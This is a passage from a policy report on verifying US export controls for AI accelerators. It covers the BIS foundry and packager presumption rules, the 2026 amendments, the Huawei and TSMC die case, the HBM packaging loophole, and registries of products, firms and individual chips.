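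The performance of AI accelerators could be checked in the same way, and the H200 rule already does part of this by requiring independent tests before export. It lacks Energy Star's later checks on products already in customers' hands, which would be harder to arrange for chips in a Chinese data centre than for refrigerators in an American shop. Origin could be retested by buying finished servers at random, opening the small chips on their boards and identifying who made them. Neither the FAR Council's proposal nor the connected-vehicle rule provides for such checks.

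## Verifying designers, foundries and packagers

The laboratory test for H200 exports works on a finished chip. A foundry has to decide much earlier whether export controls apply, when the chip is still a customer's design file and some silicon wafers. BIS wrote a rule for that stage in January 2025, and no existing scheme comes closer to certifying what an AI chip contains. Under the rule, BIS mostly certifies companies. It decides which chip designers and packagers it trusts, and a foundry may then rely on what they declare about a chip.

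### What the foundry doesn't know

A designer sends its foundry a file of the shapes to print on each layer of the chip and tells the foundry how US export rules classify the product. A dishonest designer can understate an accelerator's performance, and the foundry has little to check the claim against. Even a foundry whose contract lets it analyse the file could only partly verify the claim, because total processing performance (TPP) depends on the chip's clock speed and on how many of its billions of transistors belong to multiplying units.

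A designer can also describe a die truthfully and still mislead the foundry by having another company package several of the dies together or package one with HBM.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes "persistent efforts" to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, so the customer named on an order may have no visible tie to China. The old red flag, set at 50 billion transistors, did not cover a chip with 45 billion. Foundries had asked for firmer guidance, and public comments on the 2022 controls and later rules commonly requested more detail on how to confirm that a chip falls below the thresholds.

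US law extends export controls to many foreign chips that depend on American tools and software, so the agency can give orders to a foundry in Taiwan that uses them.

### The presumption and how to overcome it

Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packagers exporting an advanced-node logic chip (16/14 nanometres or better, or non-planar) have had to presume that it falls under paragraph .a of 3A090, the stricter part of the export control entry for AI accelerators. They must also presume that it was designed or marketed for data centres. Otherwise a customer whose chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 could avoid paragraph .a by calling it a games processor.

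The presumption covers a great many harmless products, including phone processors, car chips and network switches. It binds only foundries and packagers, and it doesn't apply to finished computers. BIS was targeting the transfer of chips from a foundry to a designer or packager.

A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption if one of three companies vouches for the chip:

| Who vouches | What it declares | Conditions |
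|---|---|---|
| The designer | TPP and performance density, showing that the chip falls outside 3A090.a | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorized", a provisional status |
| The foundry | The transistor count of the finished package | The foundry does the packaging itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China |
| The packager | The transistor count of the finished package | BIS has approved the packager |

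The word of any other customer is not enough, however detailed its datasheet.

An approved designer faces no transistor limit. Nvidia could order a network chip with 100 billion transistors and give TSMC a datasheet showing that it does little arithmetic. The other two declarations depend on the count alone, and the limit varies with the year of export and with whether the package contains HBM:

| Year of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
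|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion on a literal reading |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The limit without HBM presumably rises because ordinary chips gain transistors every few years, whereas a large logic die beside HBM will probably still be an accelerator in 2029. The dip in 2028 looks like a drafting slip, since the January text allows 35 billion for exports "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter" but gives no figure for 2028. The closing paragraph of the legal note contains a more confusing slip. It requires foundries to presume control when the count is "below" 30 billion, while the explanation published with it applies the presumption to counts "exceeding" the limit, which is the only version that makes sense.

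A customer's chip that exceeds the performance thresholds remains controlled even after an honest packager's declaration of a low transistor count has overcome the presumption.

### Counting transistors

BIS built the presumption on manufacturing node and transistor count because companies other than the designer can check them. The rule gives companies two ways to count transistors. The quick one multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimetre. The H200's die is 814 square millimetres, and a commonly cited density for that generation of TSMC's process is about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, which gives about 112 billion. The H200 actually has about 80 billion. The quick method overestimates because designers rarely pack transistors as tightly as the process allows. BIS accepted this because if the estimate is under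 30 billion, the true count will be too.

In close cases, the company can count the transistors directly by running standard design-checking software on the customer's file. This requires opening the file, so a foundry whose contract forbids that would need to renegotiate. Under either method, the company counts only the advanced logic dies in the package, not memory stacks or planar dies from older processes.

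A low transistor count doesn't guarantee low performance, however. Suppose someone cut the H200's design down to a 217-square-millimetre die with the same performance per square millimetre. The quick method would give 30 billion transistors, and the TPP would be about 4,200. That is under the 4,800 limit, but a performance density of 19.4 would still put the chip in 3A090.a, which covers chips this dense with a TPP of 1,600 or more. The die could shrink to about 82 square millimetres, with a count of 11 billion, before 3A090.a stopped covering it.

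So a packager could truthfully declare a count far below the limit for a chip that needs a licence. BIS wrote that a package under the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That is probably true of the most sought-after accelerators, which are several times larger, but it is less reassuring about small, efficient dies, which the density test is meant to catch.

### A worked example

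The transistor count works much better against attempts to evade the rules by combining dies. Consider a hypothetical 300-square-millimetre die made on a 7-nanometre process with about 91 million transistors per square millimetre. The quick method gives 27.3 billion transistors. The die has a TPP of 1,500, which is too low for any paragraph of 3A090 that covers processors, and its performance density is 1,500 ÷ 300 = 5.

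| Dies in the package | Transistor count | TPP | Performance density | Status if sold for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3 billion | 1,500 | 5 | Not controlled by 3A090 |
| 2 | 54.6 billion | 3,000 | 5 | Controlled, paragraph .b |
| 4 | 109.2 billion | 6,000 | 5 | Controlled, paragraph .a |

Before 2025, a foundry that received an order for these dies would have seen nothing wrong. The transistor count was barely half the old warning level, the customer's stated TPP was correct, and the order included no HBM. The customer could then have sent the dies to any packager and received a controlled accelerator.

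Under the January 2025 rule, the foundry must initially presume that the die is controlled. When the customer is neither an approved nor an authorized designer, the foundry can still ship by packaging each die singly in its own plant in Taiwan and declaring its 27.3 billion transistors. If the customer wants an outside packager instead, the foundry needs a declaration covering the finished package from a packager on BIS's list. An approved packager combining four dies would have to report 109.2 billion transistors, so the foundry would have to treat the die as a 3A090.a chip. It would have to do the same if the packager isn't on the list, whatever that packager declares.

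The example depends on the company that does the last packaging step being honest, and it covers only what is inside a single package. A customer that received the dies in separate packages could mount many of them on circuit boards, with slower connections between them, and no single chip would reach a threshold.

### The approved companies

BIS initially approved 33 designers and 24 packagers. Most of the designers are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block. Others include MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Sony and Mitsubishi of Japan, and Infineon, Nokia and NXP of Europe. The packagers include TSMC, Intel and Samsung, independent firms such as ASE and Amkor, and smaller ones such as KESM in Malaysia and HT Micron in Brazil. Samsung is not on the designers' list.

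Officials seem to have made the initial selection mostly by reviewing documents. For packagers, they identified companies that already handled advanced logic chips and were not headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, then vetted each one using public sources and information the government already held.

A company that wants to join either list must apply to BIS. The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from several agencies, decides on the application. The applicant describes its ownership, any ties to governments or armed forces, the advanced chips it expects to handle and their performance, and how it keeps records. An officer with authority to bind the company signs a promise to follow the rules, and the company agrees to let US officials inspect its sites.

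The committee then weighs the applicant's past customers and uses, its export-control record, its ability to prevent diversion, its relationships with other companies and the quality of its home country's export controls. It also considers whether to visit the applicant before approving it. None of this tests technical skill. The committee doesn't ask a packager to count the transistors on a sample die, although the rule relies on that skill. The omission matters less for a large packager, which routinely measures dies, than it would for a laboratory certifying security functions.

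Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country cannot join. BIS reasoned that such companies could face heavy pressure to give foundries false information. The exclusion applies regardless of a company's record, so it covers even a private Chinese designer of television chips with a clean record.

Approval has no expiry date. An approved company must promptly report any material change, such as a new owner, and BIS can suspend or revoke its status. A company that BIS turns down faces no penalty and may reapply.

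### Designers awaiting approval

Thirty-three companies are a small fraction of the world's chip designers, and BIS didn't want to halt everyone else's orders while its committee reviewed applications. It therefore created "authorized" status for designers headquartered in Taiwan or in a country, usually a US ally, in BIS's Country Group A:1 or A:5. The designer cannot be located in Macau or an embargoed country, or have an ultimate parent there. It must also agree to give its foundry certain information, which the foundry passes to BIS. The foundry may then rely on the designer's datasheet, as it would on Nvidia's.

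The foundry fills in a vetting form of 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer, and each "yes" is a warning sign that it must resolve before going ahead. They include whether the designer lacks a website, whether its telephone number belongs to a different country from its address, whether its name or managers match US restricted-party lists, whether the quantity ordered is odd for a company of its size, and whether it is paying more than the market price. A foundry's sales office could answer most of these from public records and the order itself. The questions would expose a careless front company but would be less effective against one with a proper office and a plausible history. None of them concerns the design of the chip.

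Every quarter the foundry sends BIS the completed form for each authorized designer, along with a list of the chips it made for that designer that fall, or are presumed to fall, under 3A090.a. The list gives product names, quantities, and model numbers if known. These reports could be the more useful half of the arrangement, because BIS can compare them across foundries and notice a small firm ordering a hundred thousand large dies. BIS estimated that the lists and reports together would generate 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, which works out to about 14 minutes per submission, or less than a minute for each question on the form.

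BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. Under the original rule, designers could hold it until 13 April 2026 without applying. After that date, only a designer that had applied for full approval would qualify, and its status would lapse 180 days after it applied. The rule makes no allowance for committee delays, so an honest designer could lose its status because of them.

### The April 2026 extension

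BIS postponed the change six days before it was due. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) replaced 13 April with 31 December 2026 in both places where the date appeared and left the rest of the rule unchanged. BIS said that companies needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and lead to 20 more approved designers.

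The new date makes the rule unclear for designers that applied early. The 180 days run from the day of application, so a designer that applied on 1 June 2026 used them up on 28 November, before the status became conditional. Under a literal reading, it would lose authorized status at the turn of the year unless the committee had approved it by then, whereas a designer that applied on 30 December would be covered until 28 June 2027. The summary at the head of the notice supports a more lenient reading, in which applicants get 180 days after the deadline. The summary also gives 31 December as the application deadline, although the regulation would let a designer apply later and still receive its 180 days. Designers with pending applications would be wise to get BIS's interpretation in writing.

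### The November 2026 rule

By the autumn of 2026 the January rule also had a gap. The presumption only classifies a chip, and whether a foundry needs a licence for a chip in that class depends on where the chip is going and for whom. The January rule had relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued the same week. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster noted that it was then unclear which of its elements still applied. A foundry that failed to overcome the presumption could reasonably have been unsure whether it needed a licence to send the chips to a packager in Malaysia.

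The rule of 19 November 2026 repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and created a separate licence requirement for the foundry controls. Foundries and packagers now need a licence to send a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

The same rule made the presumption harder to overcome. Transistor counts no longer help to overcome it if the designer or its ultimate parent is in any of three groups of countries that BIS treats as security, missile-proliferation or arms-embargo concerns. The exclusion also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. The National Law Review (2026) advised foundries to check the location and ultimate parent of every design customer again, because a designer with an office in an unlisted country may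 have a parent in a listed one.

| Designer | How the foundry could overcome the presumption before 19 November 2026 | How it can now |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by BIS | Designer's datasheet | Designer's datasheet |
| Authorized | Designer's datasheet, or a transistor count | Designer's datasheet, or a transistor count |
| Located in or owned from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with neither status | Transistor count | None until the designer gains one of the two statuses |
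| Owned from China | Transistor count | None, since BIS doesn't accept Chinese-owned designers |

In the worked example, a designer in Malaysia that ordered the 27.3-billion-transistor die in single packages would now fail, even though nobody disputes the transistor count. The effect on Chinese-owned designers appears to be broader. A 16-nanometre car radio chip with perhaps 2 billion transistors would face the same presumption as an accelerator if its designer had a Chinese parent company.

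Bureau of Industry and Security officials said the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists this use of foreign factories alongside two other routes to computing power that the rule tries to close, rented data centres and smuggled chips. A Chinese company that could use neither might still design its own accelerator and have a foreign foundry make it. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, identifies the target as Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip's transistor count under the limit and order the chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

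### How the industry responded

The rule's first effect, in 2025, was on where Chinese designers had their chips packaged. In February, TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relayed Chinese trade-press reports that TSMC would hold back 16-nanometre and more advanced chips unless an approved packager handled them, and that some designers were having to move their orders. If the reports were accurate, the rule was working as BIS intended. Chinese designers could still buy ordinary chips, but only if a packager that the US government trusted saw the finished product. SIA (2025), the American chipmakers' association, filed formal comments with BIS on 14 March, the deadline.

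The November 2026 change closed off that arrangement for Chinese-owned designers, but complaints have come from a wider group. Holland & Knight singled out Israel, which has many chip designers but isn't among the places whose companies can qualify as authorized. The firm warned that an Israeli designer of advanced accelerators would suffer "immediate" disruption unless BIS had already approved it, because its foundry now needs a licence to send its chips even to customers in friendly countries.

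Korean companies worry about losing work. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. According to 이, the designers that depended on transistor counts were mainly small ones without approved status, and some of these can no longer use the Korean firms without a US licence. BIS has stopped accepting the approved packagers' counts for certain customers, although the packagers have done nothing wrong. This suggests that BIS doubts whether the count is a good enough test even when an honest company does the counting.

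A legitimate start-up in Singapore can still apply for approval. But in April BIS extended its deadline partly because it needed more time to review the applications it had, and a start-up may not be able to wait months to manufacture a finished design. The agency is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

### TSMC dies in Huawei accelerators

Much of this checking stems from a case that began in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a logic die from TSMC. TSMC had needed a US licence to make such chips for Huawei since 2020. Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in the accelerator. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Sophgo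 to its Entity List of foreign companies subject to special licence requirements.

There is no official figure for the number of dies. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that government sources put it at more than 2 million, all of which had reached Huawei. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated 2.9 million. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, contains two of these dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million accelerators, or 750,000 if only about three quarters survived packaging, as Allen's industry sources said. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. On these numbers, one failure of customer checking gave Huawei enough dies to match several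 years of its own production.

The January 2025 rule would probably have stopped the order. Published estimates put the 910B's die at about 665 square millimetres. Multiplying that area by 91 million transistors per square millimetre gives about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. A Chinese designer could not have vouched for its own chip. TSMC would have needed a licence unless a direct count from the design file was below 30 billion.

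The rule would offer less protection if the designer on the order form were an authorized company in Taiwan or Europe. The foundry could then accept the designer's datasheet without doing its own count, much as TSMC could with Sophgo. The main safeguards would be the vetting form and the quarterly reports. When the provisional status ends, the committee's review of each applicant will have to replace them.

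TSMC's possible penalty shows why foundries would rather have firm rules than rely on their own judgment. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, even though TSMC said it had cut off the customer that received the dies as soon as it learned of the match.

### HBM in packages with weak processors

The other case depends on how a product is defined. The control on HBM does not cover memory that shares a package with a logic chip if the "dominant function" of the package is processing. BIS needed an exception like this because the memory controls would otherwise have covered every processor with HBM, including those slow enough to export freely.

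In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025), SemiAnalysis reported that HBM was still reaching China through this exception. It said a company in Taiwan had a packager put Samsung memory beside a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could remove the memory and reuse it. SemiAnalysis described the shipments as technically permitted. It also estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM before the controls took effect, enough for about 1.6 million accelerators with eight stacks each. That estimate does not cover stacks that arrived later inside packages.

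The foundry rule does almost nothing to prevent this. TSMC's 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die would need more than 1,000 square millimetres to reach 30 billion. No lithography machine in commercial use can print one that large in a single exposure. An approved packager could therefore declare an accurate transistor count and overcome the presumption, even with HBM in the package. The performance thresholds don't help either, because the processor is too weak to reach them.

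BIS did not tie the words "dominant function" to any number. A packager could make a rough judgment by comparing memory bandwidth with computing power. The H200 has about 0.3 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for each unit of TPP. A package with the same memory and a processor of 1,000 TPP would have 4.8, sixteen times as much, which would be a reason to ask what the customer needed it for. A fixed ratio would also catch a few legitimate chips, since some chips for scientific computing or networking combine fast memory with little AI arithmetic.

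Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that TechInsights had taken apart samples of Huawei's 910C and found older HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, along with dies from TSMC. A teardown can identify who made a stack of memory, but not whether Huawei bought it legally before December 2024 or took it out of someone else's package a year later. Published summaries of the November 2026 rule mention no change to the exception for HBM that shares a package with a processor.

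## Registries of products, firms and individual chips

People use "registry" to mean a list of approved companies, a catalogue of approved product models, or a proposed record that would track each accelerator from owner to owner. Each type lacks most of the information in the others. For example, a foundry can check in about a minute whether a designer is on BIS's list of approved companies, but the list doesn't include the chips the designer has ordered.

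| | List of product types | List of companies | Record of individual chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this model meet the requirements? | May one buy from this company, or sell to it? | Who has the chip with this serial number, and where? |
| Who may write to it | An agency or a certification body | An agency, often through a committee | The maker first, then each seller or owner |
| What triggers an update | A new model, an expired approval, a changed rule | An application, a new owner, a violation | Every sale, move or scrapping |
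| What is public | Model and maker, sometimes the test evidence | Names and often addresses | Probably nothing beyond totals |
| How an entry ends | It expires or the agency withdraws it | The agency strikes the company off | It stays, marked as destroyed, stolen or lost |

### The FCC's equipment database

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, runs one of the most open product registries. Almost anything that emits radio energy, deliberately or not, needs FCC authorization before it goes on sale. The maker of a phone or a Wi-Fi card sends a sample to a test laboratory that the FCC recognizes. A private certification body reviews the results and files the approval in the FCC's Equipment Authorization System. The maker prints an identification number on the device, and anyone can look it up on a public website and read the test reports.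 Many entries include photographs of the opened device, sometimes sharp enough to show the brands of its chips. Makers can ask the FCC to withhold circuit diagrams.

An AI server would usually be missing from this database because equipment without a transmitter can take a cheaper route, in which the maker arranges the tests, signs a declaration and keeps the paperwork in its own files. A server with eight H200s would have an entry only if it contained a radio module.

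The FCC does almost none of the testing itself, so the database's reliability depends on the laboratories. In October 2026 the FCC decided that, from December 2028, it would recognize only laboratories in the United States and in places that have a reciprocal agreement with it. The Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) reports that 82.3 percent of testing now takes place in China. Products that those laboratories have already tested will keep their authorization. The FCC is also asking for comments on checking products after they go on sale and on modernizing the database.

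### The FCC's Covered List

The FCC also publishes a registry of products it will not authorize, called the Covered List. The list began in March 2021 with equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. FCC staff maintain it, but they can add a product only if Congress or one of certain national security bodies has formally found that the product poses an unacceptable risk. They remove a product when such a body finds that it does not pose that risk.

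The entry for power inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels into grid electricity, changed within weeks. The FCC added all foreign-produced inverters with remote connections to the list on 28 July 2026. On 19 August the Department of War sent a new finding, and the next day the FCC (2026) rewrote the entry. It now covers only inverters designed to work in parallel with the public grid, and it states that a wired connection counts as a remote one.

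The revised entry also depends on hardware content. An inverter made in the United States is exempt if domestic components account for more than 65 percent of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. A rise in the price of one imported part could therefore make a domestic inverter count as foreign without any change to its design. An inverter is also exempt if it qualifies for a particular manufacturing tax credit.

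Badgi (2026), in *The FCC Covered List*, describes how the list has grown from high-risk suppliers to whole categories of foreign technology. In July 2026 the FCC extended it to components. The agency will no longer authorize a product containing a "logic-bearing hardware component" from a listed company, whoever makes the finished product (Mondaq, *FCC Expands Supply Chain Bans, Implicating Online Marketplaces*, 2026). The ban took effect on 13 October. Nine days later the FCC announced that it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because they contained chips from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company.

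A manufacturer that wants to comply has no complete list of the companies to avoid. The Covered List entry for Huawei covers all its subsidiaries and affiliates, but the FCC has so far required listed companies to name only the subsidiaries that make finished equipment. The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) notes that Huawei's 2023 filing left out HiSilicon. The FCC publishes its own list of affiliates but warns that it is not comprehensive. The entries for the drone makers DJI and Autel also cover companies that merely license technology from them. The manufacturer therefore has to make much the same supplier inquiry as a federal contractor looking for SMIC chips, and applicants must certify that their equipment is not on the Covered List.

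Adding a product to the FCC's Covered List does not normally affect units that people already own, or further sales of models that the FCC approved earlier. However, in June 2026 the FCC barred the import and marketing of previously authorized equipment that had been on the list since 2024 or earlier, according to *Recent 2026 Covered List Changes* (2026), a summary by the test laboratory BACL. A buyer who finds a valid approval in the equipment database therefore has to check the Covered List as well. The rules on recertification govern changes that a maker makes to an approved product.

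### India's trusted telecom portal

India vets telecom equipment when an operator wants to buy it. Since 15 June 2021, under a national security directive, licensed telecom operators may connect new equipment to their networks only if it is a "trusted product" from a "trusted source". An operator that wants to buy a router enters it on the government's Trusted Telecom Portal, and the vendor then gives details of its ownership and of where the critical components come from. The National Cyber Security Coordinator decides whether the source and product are trusted, guided by a committee chaired by the deputy national security adviser, with two seats for industry. The directive also lets the coordinator bar operators from buying from particular sources.

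The directive remains in force. It did not require operators to replace equipment they already had, and they may keep maintaining it. They learn the result of an application through their portal accounts, and the government does not appear to publish an open catalogue.

An Indian approval depends on both the product and the companies behind it, so it comes closer than the FCC's database to recording where a product's hardware comes from. It is also harder to keep accurate, because a router's maker can switch suppliers without changing the model number. The scheme covers an AI server only if an operator connects the server to its telecom network.

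### China's approved processors and AI chips

China's lists exist to steer public money towards domestic products. In December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center published a list of approved processors, operating systems and databases. Government bodies are supposed to buy from it, although the Financial Times heard of ways round the rule. The listed processors were all Chinese, but some used Intel's x86 architecture or Arm's. A foreign company could in theory apply, but it would have to let Chinese regulators evaluate its complete research documentation and underlying code, according to Tweakers' *Chinese overheid stopt deels met gebruik chips Intel en AMD, weert Windows*, a Dutch summary of the Financial Times report.

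The centre added a category for AI chips on 26 May 2026. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) reports nine approved chips from seven makers, including Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910 and two from Alibaba. The approvals last three years, so they expire in May 2029 unless the makers renew them.

Companies apply voluntarily in one of two windows a year, and the centre aims to finish within 90 working days, or about four months. The assessment covers core technology, security and the maker's capacity to keep developing the product, and extends from design and manufacture to supply and after-sales service, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸9款國產AI晶片通過安全測評 寒武紀未在列*, a Taiwanese news report.

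Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chip designers, is missing from the May list. In December 2025, it and Huawei were the only companies with AI processors on a separate state procurement list. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* (2026) cites an anonymous source who notes that companies choose whether to submit a chip, so a missing name does not necessarily mean a failed test. Officials can therefore learn very little from a chip's absence from any voluntary registry, although they can treat an entry as evidence.

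The Chinese list also shows that a product name can reveal little about a chip's origin. Press reports give the entry only as "Ascend 910", a name Huawei has used for several versions. One of them was the 910B with the TSMC die, while SMIC makes other Ascend chips. The evaluators may know which version they approved and who made it, but a hospital buying servers from the public list would not.

### Lists of companies

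Besides its lists of approved chip designers and packagers, BIS keeps lists that cover chip buyers. The best known is the Entity List. The committee that approves designers and packagers can also add companies to this list or remove them, and a listed company can petition for removal. In November 2026 the administration blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and several affiliates of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer that US officials suspect of helping Chinese users get around the controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

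Blacklisting a buyer stops lawful sales to it from that day. It doesn't tell anyone where the accelerators are that the buyer already has.

One company list, BIS's list of "Data Center Validated End Users", does generate records of hardware. Foreign data centres that BIS approves may receive accelerators without a separate licence for each shipment, but the company must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. The November 2026 rule has a similar arrangement for the five newly controlled countries. The Vanguard USA reported that companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips there without a licence if they meet reporting requirements.

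### Proposals to register each chip

Proposals for recording individual chips go back at least to March 2023, when Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit proposed that inspectors sample companies' chips to check how the companies train large AI models. Inspectors need to know which chips a company owns to draw a fair sample, so the scheme included a directory of chip owners. Later proposals are mostly meant to help enforce export controls, and they differ in who would have to report.

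In a report written before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis expected any US chip registry to require manufacturers to register the chips they made and owners to report transfers. Registration by manufacturers looked easy because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market, so the government would have to deal with only two or three companies. (Chinese makers supplied 41 percent of AI processors in China in 2025, but a registry meant to catch diverted American chips does not need to cover them.) Reporting transfers looked much harder because the United States had no precedent for making one foreign company report its sale to another, and the group expected allies to object to a large extension of American surveillance.

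The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed a registry for the United States alone, which avoided the problem of covering other countries. BIS would record every large cluster and the individual processors in it. Data centres would report the type and number of their chips, chipmakers would report large purchases, and large owners would report resales. The institute used the definition of "large" in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal links. That is about 100,000 H200s, counting 16-bit operations. The institute suggested that a tenth of that might be a better threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the BIS rule.

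Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist proposed a narrower approach in a June 2025 report for CNAS. A company would have to notify BIS within a month of starting any transaction that changed the owner or location of more than 100 controlled servers or similar items, if it involved a foreign company or place. BIS would keep the notices in a database. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* summarizes the plan, which would also reward whistleblowers.

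The threshold keeps small dealers out of the system, but a smuggler can also stay under it. If each item is a server with eight accelerators, an order for 99 servers contains 792 chips and needs no notice. The Malaysian shell company that ordered 2,400 chips could have split them into four orders below the threshold. Banks detect this kind of splitting by adding up a customer's transactions over time, and BIS could do the same if it could tell that four shell companies had one owner.

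The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of exported chips, including the location and current user of each.

The proposals contain few estimates of cost. Convergence Analysis concluded that BIS could not run a registry without more money from Congress. A rough calculation with invented round numbers shows how companies' reporting time would depend on the number of accelerators each report covers. If companies exported two million controlled accelerators a year in lots of 500, and each lot changed hands three times, there would be 12,000 reports. At 14 minutes each, as for the foundry reports, companies would spend 2,800 hours a year on them, less than the working time of two people. If every server with eight accelerators needed its own reports, there would be 750,000 reports, which would take the working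 time of nearly 90 people.

Checking the reports would cost the government more than storing them. If two inspectors spent a week, including travel, on each of 500 sites a year, BIS would need more than 20 full-time inspectors for these visits alone.

### What could exist within a year

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ten ways of checking on exported chips that they think BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put in place in about a year. A registry is not among the ten, but several of them need one. For example, an inspector who reads the serial numbers in a data centre can only tell whether the right chips are there by comparing them with a record of which chips should be.

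BIS already has some of the information a chip registry would need. Exporters file electronic details of each shipment with the government, and licence applications list quantities and buyers. These records show cumulative shipments, so BIS cannot tell from them whether a customer has since scrapped chips or moved them to another building. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend its inventory-log requirement for Validated End Users to other importers. That may be the easiest step towards a chip registry, since it would take a rule change and serious data centres already track their own equipment.

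The paper also suggests tracing a random sample of chips through their invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts, but rates this method's effectiveness as low. Nvidia sells through a handful of large distributors, but they sell on to many small resellers around the world, and a dishonest reseller can forge the papers. The paper rates inspections as highly effective but expensive. It also rates highly the method of asking a customer, at short notice, to send back specific chips picked at random. Nobody uses this method for export control yet. It would work only if BIS knew the serial numbers, as otherwise the customer could borrow any H200 and send that instead.

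Private auditors could do much of the work, but the government has no system for accrediting them. The administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald expect the agency to remain short of resources even if it gets the full amount.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and is pessimistic about existing controls. Export rules depend on somebody verifying a buyer's conduct after the sale and detecting diversion through third countries, but they provide no means of doing either. Ansari rates the billing and hardware records of cloud companies as usable now, since they already list the type of accelerator and the hours each customer uses. However, each company's records cover only its own business and leave out organizations that run their own machines.

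### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is trying to build a record of the AI chips it imports. Since July 2025 it has required permits to export, transit or transship high-performance American AI chips. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a new law would require data centres to disclose how many accelerators they import, how much electricity they use, and who their operators and large cloud customers are. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects were already running. Johari said some tenants had rented data centre space, imported chips and then re-exported them.

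The duty would cover only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). If the cabinet approves the bill, ministers expect to put it before Parliament in 2027.

"We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Malaysia's Parliament on 1 December. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he has asked Washington for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's chips, so that officials can create entries in a public registry and watch for re-exports. Some of what Malaysia wants must already be in US export filings, which BIS and US customs can read but do not publish. A sale by a Singapore reseller to a company in Malaysia might not be in either country's files.

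The minister has also declined to act on accusations alone. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* quotes Johari asking for the shipping manifests of any alleged re-export before the government proceeds. A registry would help meet this fair demand, because a manifest for departing servers is hard to match to anything without a record of arrivals.

Malaysia seems to hope that electricity use will expose missing chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that chips cannot be counted from power figures, because accelerators rarely draw their rated power and other equipment uses electricity too. A thousand H200s running at their full 700 watts each draw 0.7 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the load of a 50-megawatt site, so an ordinary change in workload would hide their removal. Power data could still expose a data centre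 that imported 10,000 accelerators and never switched them on.

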